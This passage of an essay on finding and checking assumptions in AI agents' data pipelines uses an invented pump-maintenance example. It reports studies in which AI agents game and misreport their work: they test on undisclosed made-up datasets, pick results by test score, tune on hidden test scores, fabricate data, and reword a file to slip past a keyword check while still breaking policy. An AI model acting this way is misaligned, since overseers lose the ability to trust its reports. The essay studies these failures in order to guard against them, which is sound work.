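When the result is an average, an analyst can find the five pumps by sorting a column. For a more complicated analysis, the analyst would have to try different sets of rows, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to remove 10 rows from 1,000. Broderick, Giordano and Meager avoid this search in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). They give each row a weight of 1, which would drop to 0 if the row were removed, and calculate how fast the result changes with each weight, a rate called the row's influence. They then sort the rows by influence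 and add up the largest values until the predicted change would overturn the conclusion.

The share of the data that must be removed to reverse a conclusion measures how fragile that conclusion is. Rerunning the analysis once without those rows shows whether the conclusion reverses as predicted. Broderick and colleagues reversed some results from high-profile economics studies by removing less than 1% of the data, even where the standard errors were small. A small standard error means that random sampling is unlikely to have produced the result, but the result may still depend on a few unusual rows.

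The prediction is most accurate when the analyst removes few rows, as *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) notes in applying the test to gene activity in single cells. This case also matters most, since few people would worry about a conclusion that changes when half the data is removed. The test suits regressions and similar methods better than large neural networks, where a row's influence is harder to estimate and confirming the prediction requires retraining.

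In the pump pipeline, the test might find a pump whose maintenance log the agent had joined to another pump's readings, but it would miss the stale calibration factor because that error affects every row.

### The value of a check

An assumption can account for most of the variation in a forecast that nobody acts on, so its share of the variance doesn't measure how much money could be lost if it is wrong. Value of information is the expected loss avoided by learning whether an assumption is true before acting on it, so it takes the decision into account. Decision analysts developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer (1959) for measuring it in money, and Howard (1967) for defining it as the most a person should pay for the information.

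For perfect information, the definition is

Value = E[max*ₐ* *U*(*a*, *θ*)] − max*ₐ* E[*U*(*a*, *θ*)]

where *a* is an action, *θ* is the truth, and *U* is the payoff. The first term is the average payoff for someone who learns the truth and then picks the best action. The second is the payoff for someone who has to pick the action that is best on average.

Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* uses the example of a $500 suit and a 10% chance of heavy rain. Without an umbrella, the expected loss is $50, so someone without a forecast should buy a $20 umbrella. Someone with a perfect forecast buys it only if it is going to rain, at an average cost of $2. The forecast is therefore worth $18, not $50, because the person would have protected the suit even without it.

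The pump example is simpler. It assumes that without a check the company goes ahead, that each error causes a separate loss, and that a perfect check lets the company correct the error at no further cost. The value of each check is then the probability of an error times the loss. The figures below, like the rest of the example, are invented, and every check costs €200.

| Assumption | Probability that it is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Value of a perfect check | Value minus cost |
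|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration factor | 0.1 | €270,000 | €27,000 | €26,800 |
| Number of crews | 0.2 | €100,000 | €20,000 | €19,800 |
| Time zone | 0.2 | €10,000 | €2,000 | €1,800 |
| Learning rate | 0.3 | €5,000 | €1,500 | €1,300 |
| Electricity price | 0.5 | €0 | €0 | −€200 |

The electricity price is the most doubtful assumption in the pipeline, but checking it is worth nothing because the company will repair the same pumps whatever the price is. In a lecture from the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, an expert's forecast that the market will rise is likewise worth nothing to an investor who would have bought the riskier stock anyway.

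The calibration factor is the least doubtful of the five assumptions, but it is the most valuable to check. A bad learning rate would mostly waste computing, while an error in the number of crews could leave pumps shut down with nobody available to repair them. The first two checks account for €47,000 of the €50,500 total, or 93%.

Real companies rarely know such probabilities. *Information Collection*, an MIT lecture by de Neufville, teaches students to be sceptical of detailed calculations of this kind, because the probabilities behind them are assumptions too. De Neufville recommends using the value of perfect information as a quick upper limit, since no real check can be worth more. The limit for the electricity price is zero, so it isn't worth checking.

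Rough probabilities may still be enough for a decision. Checking the calibration factor costs €200, which pays off unless the chance of an error is below 200 ÷ 270,000, or about 1 in 1,350, so the company doesn't need to know whether the true chance is 5% or 20%. The order of the top two assumptions is less certain, because the one about the crews would rank first if the chance of a wrong calibration factor were below 7.4%. The order doesn't matter if there is time to check both.

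The €270,000 loss is harder to calculate, because somebody has to rerun the pipeline with a factor of 1.25 and count the additional failing pumps. An agent that is confident the factor is 1.0 may never do that rerun.

### Ranges, fabricated values and shared errors

A fair criticism is that a ranking is only as good as the ranges chosen for the inputs. Saltelli and colleagues' textbook shows how much these ranges matter, using a model of the early stage of an epidemic. The model's main inputs are the rate of contact between people and the chance that a contact passes on the infection. The book repeats the analysis with lower contact rates, to represent public health measures, and keeps the same range for the chance of infection.

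| Average contact coefficient | First-order index, chance of infection | First-order index, contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The chance of infection falls from first place to a distant second, although nothing about it has changed. Its total index is still 0.32 in the last case, but most of that comes from its interaction with the contact rate. The contact rates in this example did differ, but an analyst who guessed them wrongly would get the same shift in ranking.

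Analysts may also choose ranges to suit themselves. Saltelli and colleagues warn in their review that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty of their inputs to get a more convenient result. An agent asked for a robust finding could do the same if it sets its own ranges. The best safeguard is to publish the ranges, have someone other than the agent set them, and repeat the analysis with wider ones. If the same few assumptions stay at the top of the ranking, the exact ranges don't matter much.

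Fabricated and stale values are a harder problem, because the truth may lie outside any range that looks plausible. Suppose the agent allows the calibration factor to vary by 2% around 1.0. A pump then counts as failing if its raw reading is above a cut-off between 9.8 and 10.2. The correct cut-off is 8, so no cut-off in that range catches the 60 failing pumps that the agent labelled healthy, and the agent may well conclude that the factor is harmless. Varying the readings by 10% or even 50% would not have helped the agent that reported 2,400 rows of sensor data from an empty file, because its false assumption was that the readings existed.

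One reply is to first ask how much a value would have to change to alter the decision, and then ask whether it could be wrong by that much. The textbook describes a method for this called Monte Carlo filtering. The analyst runs the model with very wide ranges, sorts the runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and looks for inputs whose values differ between the two groups. With factors from 0.5 to 2, the pump pipeline would produce very different repair lists, and the factor would differ clearly between the acceptable and unacceptable runs. An engineer could then say whether a factor of 1.25 was possible.

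To account for made-up data, the company can list "these readings came from our sensors" as a separate assumption, with its own probability and loss. This works only if somebody thinks to list it. Saltelli and colleagues stress that a sensitivity analysis does not cover assumptions outside the chosen inputs. For policy questions, they suggest adding sensitivity auditing, a wider review of how people built the model.

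Inputs can also be wrong together. The error propagation formula above assumes independent errors. For two inputs with slopes *a* and *b*, the general version is

Var(*Y*) ≈ *a*²*σ*₁² + *b*²*σ*₂² + 2*ab* Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two inputs tend to be too high or too low together. If both slopes and both standard deviations are 1, the variance is 2 for independent errors, 4 for errors that always match, and 0 for errors that always cancel. The standard Morris and Saltelli designs also assume independent inputs. It is possible to analyse dependent ones, but Saltelli and colleagues say that this takes many more runs. They advise modelling the connection explicitly where possible.

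Assumptions in an agent's pipeline are often connected by a shared source. If the calibration factor and the number of crews both came from the same old document, the analyst can ask whether the document is out of date instead of questioning each value separately. The answer also changes the value of later checks. Suppose the company finds that the factor is out of date, and therefore raises its estimate of the chance that the crew number is wrong from 20% to 60%. Checking the crew number is now worth €60,000 instead of €20,000, and the company also needs to re-estimate the chance that any other value from the document is wrong.

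## The case for searching for assumptions nobody has listed

A ranking covers only the assumptions on the list. Suppose that when a pump wears out, the company gives its number to the replacement. In stage 2, the agent joins maintenance logs to sensor readings by pump number, so it attaches some old pumps' failures to new pumps' healthy readings. The agent wrote a join that works only if a number always refers to the same machine, without ever deciding that this was true. The value-of-information table for the pump pipeline has no row for this assumption, and nothing in the arithmetic would show that a row was missing.

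Several of the failures described earlier came from unlisted assumptions. The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue assumed it had the whole sales table, and the agent that spent a night improving a training script assumed the saved file was the one that ran. Colleagues can question an assumption once somebody writes it down, so those that last long enough to do serious damage are likely to be ones nobody wrote down. Some of the time spent ranking known assumptions would therefore be better spent searching for unlisted ones.

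*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes a case that supports searching for unlisted assumptions. The safety model for a planned radioactive waste store under Yucca Mountain in the US combined 286 smaller models. One important input was the speed at which water seeps down through the rock, which the modellers put at between 0.02 and 1 mm a year. Researchers then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store, so water must have reached it from the surface within decades. The estimate rose to about 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the original range. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, although it has fissures and faults, and varying the seepage rate within the original range could not have revealed that mistake.

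The other case is a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, compared with a national total of 110. De Jong and colleagues later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which the original report had not stated. A group of experts, including some from the institute that made the estimate, ranked the assumptions by their likely influence and scored the evidence for them. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support. The group found the most troublesome ones in numbers the institute had taken from other fields, such as the relative risks from earlier medical studies.

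The power-line case is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The experts estimated each assumption's influence rather than measuring it. The assumption they ranked highest, that power lines cause leukaemia at all, was also already known, because the ministry that ordered the estimate had asked the institute to assume it.

### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli and colleagues wrote their seven rules of sensitivity auditing for models that inform government policy, but most of them apply to an agent's pipeline with little change.

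| Rule | What the auditor does | Example from the pump pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check for rhetorical use of models | Asks who wanted this result and whether the model could have given another | Finds out whether management had already cut the repair budget |
| 2. Hunt for assumptions | Goes through the calculation and writes down what each step takes for granted | Notes that the join needs one number per machine |
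| 3. Detect garbage in, garbage out | Looks for inputs whose uncertainty somebody has understated to make the result look firm | Questions a calibration factor with no margin of error |
| 4. Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Tests the result before critics do | Reruns the pipeline with other factors |
| 5. Aim for transparency | Gives outsiders what they need to reproduce the result | Hands over the data, code and logs |
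| 6. Do the right sums | Asks whether the model answers the question people have | Asks whether mechanics need a list of all failing pumps or only of those that would stop production |
| 7. Focus the analysis | Varies all the assumptions together and measures the one result that matters | Compares repair lists instead of recall |

A careful sensitivity analysis already covers much of rules 3, 4 and 7. The rules mainly add a search for assumptions, the question of whether the sums are the right ones, and a wider choice of auditors. Saltelli and colleagues want people from other disciplines and people affected by the result to take part. A mechanic would probably know that replacement pumps get the old pumps' numbers, while a second data scientist could reread the join and still miss the problem.

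### Scoring where a number came from

An auditor who has found an assumption needs some way to judge it. In 1990, Funtowicz and Ravetz introduced a notation for this called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the number's margin of error, the assessment is an expert's view of how reliable the claim is, and the pedigree describes how people produced the number.

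Auditors score pedigree on several criteria, each with five levels. The table below uses four criteria that Saltelli and colleagues list for a measured quantity. The scores are invented and range from 0 (weakest) to 4 (strongest).

| Criterion | 1.0, from the old document | 1.25, from the current certificate |
|---|---|---|
| How close the measured thing is to the quantity needed | 2 (the same sensors, years ago) | 4 (the same sensors, this year) |
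| Empirical basis, from crude speculation to a large sample of direct measurements | 2 (sample size unknown) | 3 (20 sensors) |
| Rigour of the method | 2 (a standard method, few details) | 4 (best available practice) |
| Validation, from none to comparison with independent measurements | 0 (none) | 4 (a handheld meter agrees) |
| Total out of 16 | 6 | 15 |

The pedigree scores become useful alongside a sensitivity analysis, because the assumptions that deserve the most scrutiny have both a weak pedigree and a strong effect on the result. The calibration factor is one of these. A stale value can look identical to a current one in the code, but its age and lack of validation lower its score.

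Fabricated values are harder to score because the agent may have made up the pedigree too, so the scores are meaningful only if the auditor opens the cited source. An auditor who read only the false attribution for Kimi's centrifuge speed might have given the speed a 2 or 3 for empirical basis.

### Methods from military planning and intelligence

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND, a US research institute, developed for the Army's long-range planning. It starts from a finished plan and looks for what the plan needs to be true. The term "load-bearing" comes from a later account by Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book of the same name from 2002. The method has five steps, shown here for the number of repair crews:

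1. The planner lists the plan's assumptions, including "six repair crews will be available".
2. The planner picks out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period, as a resignation could here.
3. For each of these, the planner chooses signposts, which are warning signs that the assumption is failing. A crew member handing in notice is one.
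4. Shaping actions make the assumption more likely to hold. The company could offer the crews longer contracts.
5. Hedging actions prepare for its failure. The company could arrange for a contractor to supply crews at short notice.

Dewar and colleagues advise looking for unstated assumptions by asking what each choice in a plan implies about the world. An army that decides to stress attack over defence must be assuming something about its future enemies. A promise to train excellent soldiers implies very little, because no army would plan to do otherwise.

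The same advice works for code. Suppose the agent deletes every sensor reading of zero. This makes sense only if a zero means that the pump was switched off. If some sensors also return zero when they overload, the agent has deleted the most extreme readings. An auditor can go through each filter, join, default setting and filled-in missing value and ask what would have to be true for it to be right.

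Dewar and colleagues used the method on a draft of the Army's future doctrine and found 23 assumptions, 15 of which were stated in the documents. They give nine of the 23 as examples. In hindsight, they thought only the unstated assumptions among those nine were arguably important, such as the assumption that US long-range weapons would be effective. This supports searching for unlisted assumptions, although the same researchers designed the method and judged which assumptions were important.

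Dewar also explains how an assumption can drop off a list. An organisation states it openly at first, but after the plan succeeds, the assumption becomes part of standard procedure and eventually nobody thinks to question it. Something similar happened to the definition that Claude inherited in the postal voting study.

US intelligence agencies use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check, which takes an hour or two. Analysts write down their current conclusion and list every premise it needs, stated or not. They then ask why each premise must be true and what would undermine it, and keep only those the conclusion can't do without. One standard question, well suited to catching stale values, is whether an assumption might have been true in the past but is less so now.

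### A register entry for the calibration factor

An assumption register lists each assumption's value, source and date, what depends on it, and the test that would refute it. The entry below adds pedigree scores, signposts, and shaping and hedging actions. Its details are invented, and it shows what the company could have known before anyone checked the factor.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Multiplying a raw sensor reading by 1.0 gives vibration in mm/s |
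| Where it enters | Stage 1, in the unit conversion |
| Source | Sensor manual, page 14, which the agent found in a shared folder |
| Date of source | March 2019 |
| Last confirmed | Never |
| Plausible range | 0.5 to 2 until somebody checks |
| Pedigree | 6 out of 16, with 0 for validation |
| Dependants | All vibration data, the failure labels for training and testing, the model, the reported recall, the repair list |
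| Effect if wrong | At 1.25, the number of pumps on the repair list rises from 36 to 90 |
| Test that would refute it | Measure five running pumps with a handheld meter. The factor is wrong if the readings differ from the data by a similar ratio on all five |
| Evidence that does not count | The 90% recall, because the test labels use the same factor |
| Signposts | A new calibration certificate, replacement sensors, or more than eight breakdowns among pumps the model called healthy |
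| Shaping action | Ask the supplier to send every new certificate to the maintenance office |
| Hedging action | Have mechanics measure 20 "healthy" pumps each month |
| Person responsible | The head of maintenance |

The limit of eight breakdowns is twice the four misses the company expects from the model. If the average were four, chance alone would produce more than eight only about 2% of the time.

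A full entry like this takes perhaps half an hour to write, so a company would reserve it for assumptions that much else depends on and give the rest a single line. The list of dependants also saves work later, because when the mechanic's readings show the factor is wrong, the company knows which results to throw away.

### Auditing AI-written research

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), mentioned earlier, gives some idea of what an auditor can find in agents' work. It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source AI scientist systems that take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. The systems had to build models that sorted sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, a task the researchers invented so that the systems could not have seen it in training. The researchers looked for four pitfalls.

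| Pitfall | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing convenient benchmarks | Took the first four on the list in 82.4% of its selections | Chose from the easiest group 47.1% of the time when it saw earlier scores, and 18.0% when it didn't |
| Letting test data leak into training | Not found | Not found |
| Reporting only flattering metrics | Not found, but its choice depended on which metric the prompt listed first | Not found, but it sometimes used metrics of its own instead |
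| Selecting results by test score | Picked the weakest of five candidates in 10% of trials when that candidate had the best test score, up from 1% | Did so in 49% of trials, up from 0% |

The search for leaks also turned up a problem that was not on the list of pitfalls. Luo and colleagues had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a properly tested model could not be expected to score above about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, although it had not seen the test labels. In those four runs and one other, it had tested its model on part of the dataset or on a new dataset that it made up. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one of its 20 runs and an invented dataset in another, and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. Neither of its papers on those runs mentioned this, and some of The AI Scientist's papers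 didn't either.

The unlisted assumption here was that the systems had used the data they received. A reader would hardly think to question that, and few authors would think to state it. The researchers noticed because they knew the highest possible score and then read the code.

A follow-up experiment measured how much such records help. For each pitfall, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash audited 200 projects, half of which contained the pitfall.

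| What the auditor received | Pitfalls detected | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| The paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding logs and code raised its accuracy on every pitfall, most of all on data leaks, where it rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research, and the same reasoning applies to a company that receives a finished model and a report.

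The experiment provides less evidence about searching for unlisted assumptions, because the auditor was always told which pitfall to look for. An auditor with no hint would presumably find fewer pitfalls. The researchers also planted some of the pitfalls by hand, including the data leaks, and edited the logs to match. False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where most projects may be free of any one pitfall. If 100 out of 1,000 projects had a given pitfall, the auditor would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so 22% of its warnings would be right.

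The study dates from September 2025, and newer agents would give different percentages. Undisclosed datasets are probably still a problem, since the AI judge in Fei and colleagues' 2026 study often found agents relying on their own synthetic data or a shortcut. The result about test data is now less reassuring, because one agent in the 2026 study tuned its alarm thresholds on hidden test scores.

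### Gaps in an agent's own register

An agent writing the register can list only the assumptions it has noticed, although it would work quickly and its entries would look thorough. The agent that added up half a sales table might have recorded the currency and the date range but not the assumption that the table was complete. In that experiment, telling agents never to fabricate values did not reduce wrong answers about partial data, and telling them to list their assumptions could fail for the same reason.

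A program can fill some of the gaps by extracting every constant, filter, join and default setting from the code. It would have listed the calibration factor even if the agent had never thought about it. It would also have listed the join by pump number, but somebody would still have to realise what the join assumes. Missing code is harder still to catch, since a pipeline that never checks the number of rows has no line to extract.

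The other remedy is to show the list to outsiders. Dewar suggests including a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites the outsiders to add one. An outsider needs to know things the author doesn't, because a second copy of the same agent may well miss the same assumptions.

### When to stop searching

Unlike a ranking, a search for unlisted assumptions has no definite end. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can't know when they have found them all. They expect repeated planning rounds to fill in the list over the years, and think working on the most important assumptions already found matters more than completing it. An agent may build a pipeline in an afternoon and never return to it, so a company would have to carry its register of assumptions from one pipeline to the next to get the same benefit.

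Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals, and their solution gives a rough stopping rule. Two people search the pipeline separately. Suppose one finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's assumptions, so they probably found about half of all there are. The estimated total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two people have found 25 of an estimated 30 assumptions, which leaves about five. If their lists had shared only three, the estimate would be 100 and most of the assumptions would still be unfound. The method requires the two searches to be independent and all assumptions to be equally easy to find. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. If both people overlook the same subtle assumptions, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low.

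People who want to block a result can also exploit an endless search. Saltelli and colleagues cite a former US official's account of how industry exaggerated uncertainty to hold off stricter limits on exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal. Anyone who dislikes a repair list can always name another unchecked assumption. A company can limit this by setting the hours for the search in advance and asking objectors how their assumption would change the list.

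### Evidence that the methods work

The main weakness of this view is the lack of evidence that searching improves results. Dewar admits it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented, and offers examples instead. In one example from late 2000, his team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. Dewar and colleagues propose judging the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a much easier test to pass than whether their plans turn out better.

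Intelligence agencies have invested heavily in related techniques, especially since their failure over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, reported in 2016 that there was little or no evidence on whether particular techniques corrected the errors they were meant to correct. The few experiments they found had mixed results:

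- Structured testing of hypotheses clearly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and had little effect in the other.
- Analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with every explanation, reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence.
- Writing scenarios made predictions less accurate in two experiments, though agencies use scenarios to explore possible futures and not to predict.
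- Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held.

Artner and colleagues also reviewed a small sample of intelligence reports. Those that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, but more thorough analysts may have been more likely to use the techniques. Later experiments also gave little support to analysis of competing hypotheses. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) casts doubt on its value and finds statistical methods more promising. Across six experiments, the technique had little or no overall benefit and may have done harm.

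These null results are for techniques related to the key assumptions check, not the check itself. They also involve judgments about matters such as a foreign government's intentions, where an analyst who doubts an assumption often can't check it. A company that doubts its calibration factor can send a mechanic to a pump, so finding the assumption is more likely to lead to a correction. Researchers could test this by planting unlisted faults, such as reused pump numbers, in pipelines that agents have built. One group of auditors would search for assumptions while another spent the same hours on stage checks. The researchers would then compare how many wrong repair lists each group prevented.

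## The case for software that rejects unsupported values

A company could have a well-designed assumption register and still use the wrong calibration factor because somebody in a hurry skipped the entry. AI models miss things too, and they often carry on after noticing a problem, as Fei and colleagues found in most of the runs they examined. Software applies the same rule on every run. Under the strict version of this approach, a pipeline should reject any value with no recorded source, however plausible it looks and however sure the agent is of it.

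### Warnings and refusals

A milder design attaches a warning to a doubtful value and lets the agent decide whether to use it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) compared the two designs. They asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The agents got their counts from an API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. The researchers made the API fail silently. For example, it would ignore one of the conditions but still report success.

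Their software, SilentGuard, detects such faults by sending extra requests and checking whether the counts add up. Suppose a catalogue lists 300 pumps over ten years old, and an agent asks how many of them have a new bearing. The old pumps with a new bearing and the old pumps without one must add up to 300. If the API ignores the condition about bearings, it returns 300 for each group, for a total of 600. SilentGuard can therefore reject the count without knowing the correct number.

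| What happens to a count that fails the check | Wrong answers, average of seven models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| The agent gets a warning | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| The agent gets a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| The software withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% to 4% |

The agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 on runs without faults, but most still reported the number. Stronger models had the same problem. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without SilentGuard and 0.5% with it.

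SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by refusing to answer. With it, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% on runs with faults and stayed at 84.9% on runs without them. The 1.7% figure applies only to faults that the check can detect. On six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote afterwards, the share of wrong answers fell from 61.1% only to 24.5%, because some faults leave the sums intact. In the pump pipeline, a refusal would prevent a wrong repair list, but the company would still have to find the right factor.

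Few values come with a sum that has to add up, so a pipeline also needs more general rules.

| Mechanism | What it rejects | Reported failure it would probably have stopped | Stale pump factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and range checks | Data with unexpected columns, types or values | The renamed field at InMarket | Probably missed |
| Provenance records | Values with no recorded source | The 2,400 sensor readings from an empty file | Missed |
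| Expiry dates | Values that nobody has confirmed recently | The outdated definition of universal postal voting | Caught |
| Checksums | Files that have changed since somebody saved them | The learning rate that a linter kept changing | Missed |
| Ban on silent defaults | Unreported replacements for missing data | The empty folder at InMarket | Missed |

### Schema and range checks

A schema describes in machine-readable form what data should look like, including its columns, types and permitted values. The idea is older than AI agents. *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) describes TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool that Breck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to check each new batch of data against a schema. According to *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), the tool derives the schema from earlier data and alerts the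 user to anomalies, and the user then corrects the data or updates the schema. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) explains that testing the model isn't enough because the held-out data probably has the same corruption as the training data, so a bad model still passes.

A rule helps only if a program can check it. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent malformed requests to commercial data services from 27 companies. When the schema stated the rule in a form a program could check, all 111 bad requests returned an explicit error. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 failed silently. One service found 28,417 people with the seniority "vp" and none with "vice_president", and reported success both times. Adding the permitted words to the schema cut AI models' failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. All four researchers have ties to Monid, the company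 whose platform carried the requests, but they published an identifier for every call so that others can check the results. They also found that only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions had any rule a program could check.

Range checks depend on somebody choosing a useful range. Penkov and Shen (2026, *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*) found a coating listed as 319.4 metres thick in their laboratory's records, presumably because somebody had picked the wrong unit. A rule that compares each value with its margin of error would miss this, because the margin, 15.3 metres, is in the same wrong unit. A limit on plausible thickness would catch it. Their notebook software now rejects out-of-range values from agents, but an agent can still set an override.

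The stale pump factor is harder to catch. Any range that includes the correct factor of 1.25 will probably include 1.0 as well, and a reading of 9.6 mm/s looks ordinary. Summary statistics could reveal the error if the schema came from data converted with the right factor, because every new reading would be 20% too low and 4% of pumps would appear to be failing instead of 10%. But if the agent derived the schema from its own converted data, the expected statistics would contain the same error.

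Tighter rules also raise more false alarms. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that existing validation methods often raised them on columns of text, so people frequently had to step in. A company that gets too many false alarms may start approving every flagged value.

### Provenance records

A provenance record states where a value came from and what people or programs did to it. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, built a strict version for agents that analyse X-ray observations. Before an agent can finish, a program checks its report and accepts a number only in one of three cases:

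- The number appears in the recorded output of an approved tool.
- It appears in the user's request.
- The report gives its location in a cited paper.

The program doesn't accept results from synthetic data or anything the agent computed outside the approved tools. This rule would probably have stopped the agent that reported 2,400 sensor readings from an empty file, because a script it had just written would not have been an approved tool. It might not have caught the centrifuge speed that Kimi invented. Text extracted from PDF files is unreliable, so the program doesn't compare cited numbers with the papers, and an agent could get a number accepted by making up a page reference.

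New tools must pass automatic checks before joining the approved set. Zhou planted 65 defects in tools to see how many the checks would stop.

| Planted defect | Number planted | Stopped automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a forbidden word in the text | 8 | 7 |
| Invented values, without one | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 |
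| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 |
| Plausible fixed constant, or incomplete data accepted as complete | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or tool description | 7 | 4 |
| Defect that exploits a known gap in the checks | 6 | 0 |

The automatic checks stopped 18 defects and left the other 47 to an AI reviewer. They did best when a defect broke an explicit rule. They stopped none of the ten defects that involved a plausible fixed constant, like the stale pump factor, or incomplete data accepted as complete, like the half-read sales table that led an agent to report $32,000 in revenue.

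An agent can also satisfy an explicit rule without fixing the problem behind it. Zhou's checks search new code for 35 phrases that often accompany made-up results. The checks rejected one test file because it contained the word "synthetic". The coding agent reworded the text and the file passed, even though its tests still wrote tables of hand-picked numbers, which the pipeline's policy forbade.

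Even a perfect provenance check would accept the stale pump factor, because it comes from a real source, page 14 of the sensor manual. Zhou also argues that provenance establishes where a number came from but not whether it is correct.

Rejecting every value without a source would also block good data. Penkov and Shen examined 26 values that people had typed into their notebook during six studies without linking them to their source files. Thirteen matched the attached files, four differed, and nine had nothing to compare them with. The new version of the notebook marks values without a source link "Unknown" instead of rejecting them.

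A record is more useful if it shows how good its source is, as pedigree scores do. *Comparability in the public olfactory record* (2026), a paper on smell data, attaches a verification level and a date to each derived value. If the value came from text, the record also includes the original sentence.

### Expiry dates

Agents don't reliably look at such records. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One note warned against repeating a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. In the main experiment, the agents looked up that note's source about one time in five, and 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated warning. When the software used one of the two lookups for that note, 145 of 150 decisions followed the newer record, up from 34. The experimenter had told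 the software which note mattered, but a real pipeline would need a way to identify it. Showing the agents the date of the latest record for each note did not clearly change which notes they checked.

If a value has an expiry date, the pipeline stops using it after that date until somebody confirms it. The sensor manual is from March 2019, so a limit of one or two years would have prevented the agent from using the manual's factor. This works only if the value's age is counted from the date in the document, because the file's date may be the day somebody saved a copy.

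Expiry dates create regular work. If a pipeline has 300 assumptions and each expires after a year, somebody has to confirm 25 a month. At €200 per check, that costs €5,000 a month. A company would probably set short time limits only for the assumptions that its important results depend on.

Software can also retire a value as soon as a newer one arrives. An ordinary similarity search can't do this. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, notes that every saved version of a fact matches a question about it, so the search has no basis for preferring the current one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that such searches led to outdated answers 15% to 40% of the time when the system had to answer. A fixed rule that retired the old value whenever a new one contradicted it cut that rate to about zero. In the pump example, the rule would work only if the current calibration certificate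 were in the same store as the manual. If the certificate were kept elsewhere, such as in the maintenance office, only an expiry date would help.

### Checksums and silent defaults

A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it almost always changes if the file does. Dip and colleagues set up their experiments so that a run would not start if the code's checksum had changed. The same precaution would have exposed the altered learning rate in the overnight experiment before the first affected run.

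Missing checksums also make old results hard to investigate. Penkov and Shen found a stored hardness of 14.1 gigapascals for a coating whose file now gave 8.97. They could not tell from the database whether the file, the software or the selection of measurements had changed, partly because 62% of the files had no checksum. In the pump example, the manual and the code have not changed since they were saved, so their checksums would match.

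Programs often replace missing data with a default, such as zero or an average. This keeps the pipeline running but hides the gap from later stages. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes stricter software for preparing training data. The software saves each discarded example to a separate file with the reason, and its developers treat any unrecorded loss as a bug.

Automatic repairs can hide problems in the same way. Dip and colleagues tried a version of their software that used another method to recount when a count failed the check. On the six new kinds of fault, this version returned 79 correct counts out of 216, compared with 41 for SilentGuard, but it also returned 102 wrong counts instead of 53 and marked the extra 49 as verified.

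A ban on silent defaults would not have applied to the pump factor, because the agent found 1.0 in a document. But 1.0 is also the natural default for a conversion factor, since multiplying by it changes nothing, so an agent with no document might well have made the same error.

### RADAR: checking operations against recorded evidence

Yan and colleagues combined several of these ideas in RADAR, a system that checks a data-analysis agent's operations as the agent works. They compared it with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly reviews its own plans and results but had still made 405 silent errors in their audit.

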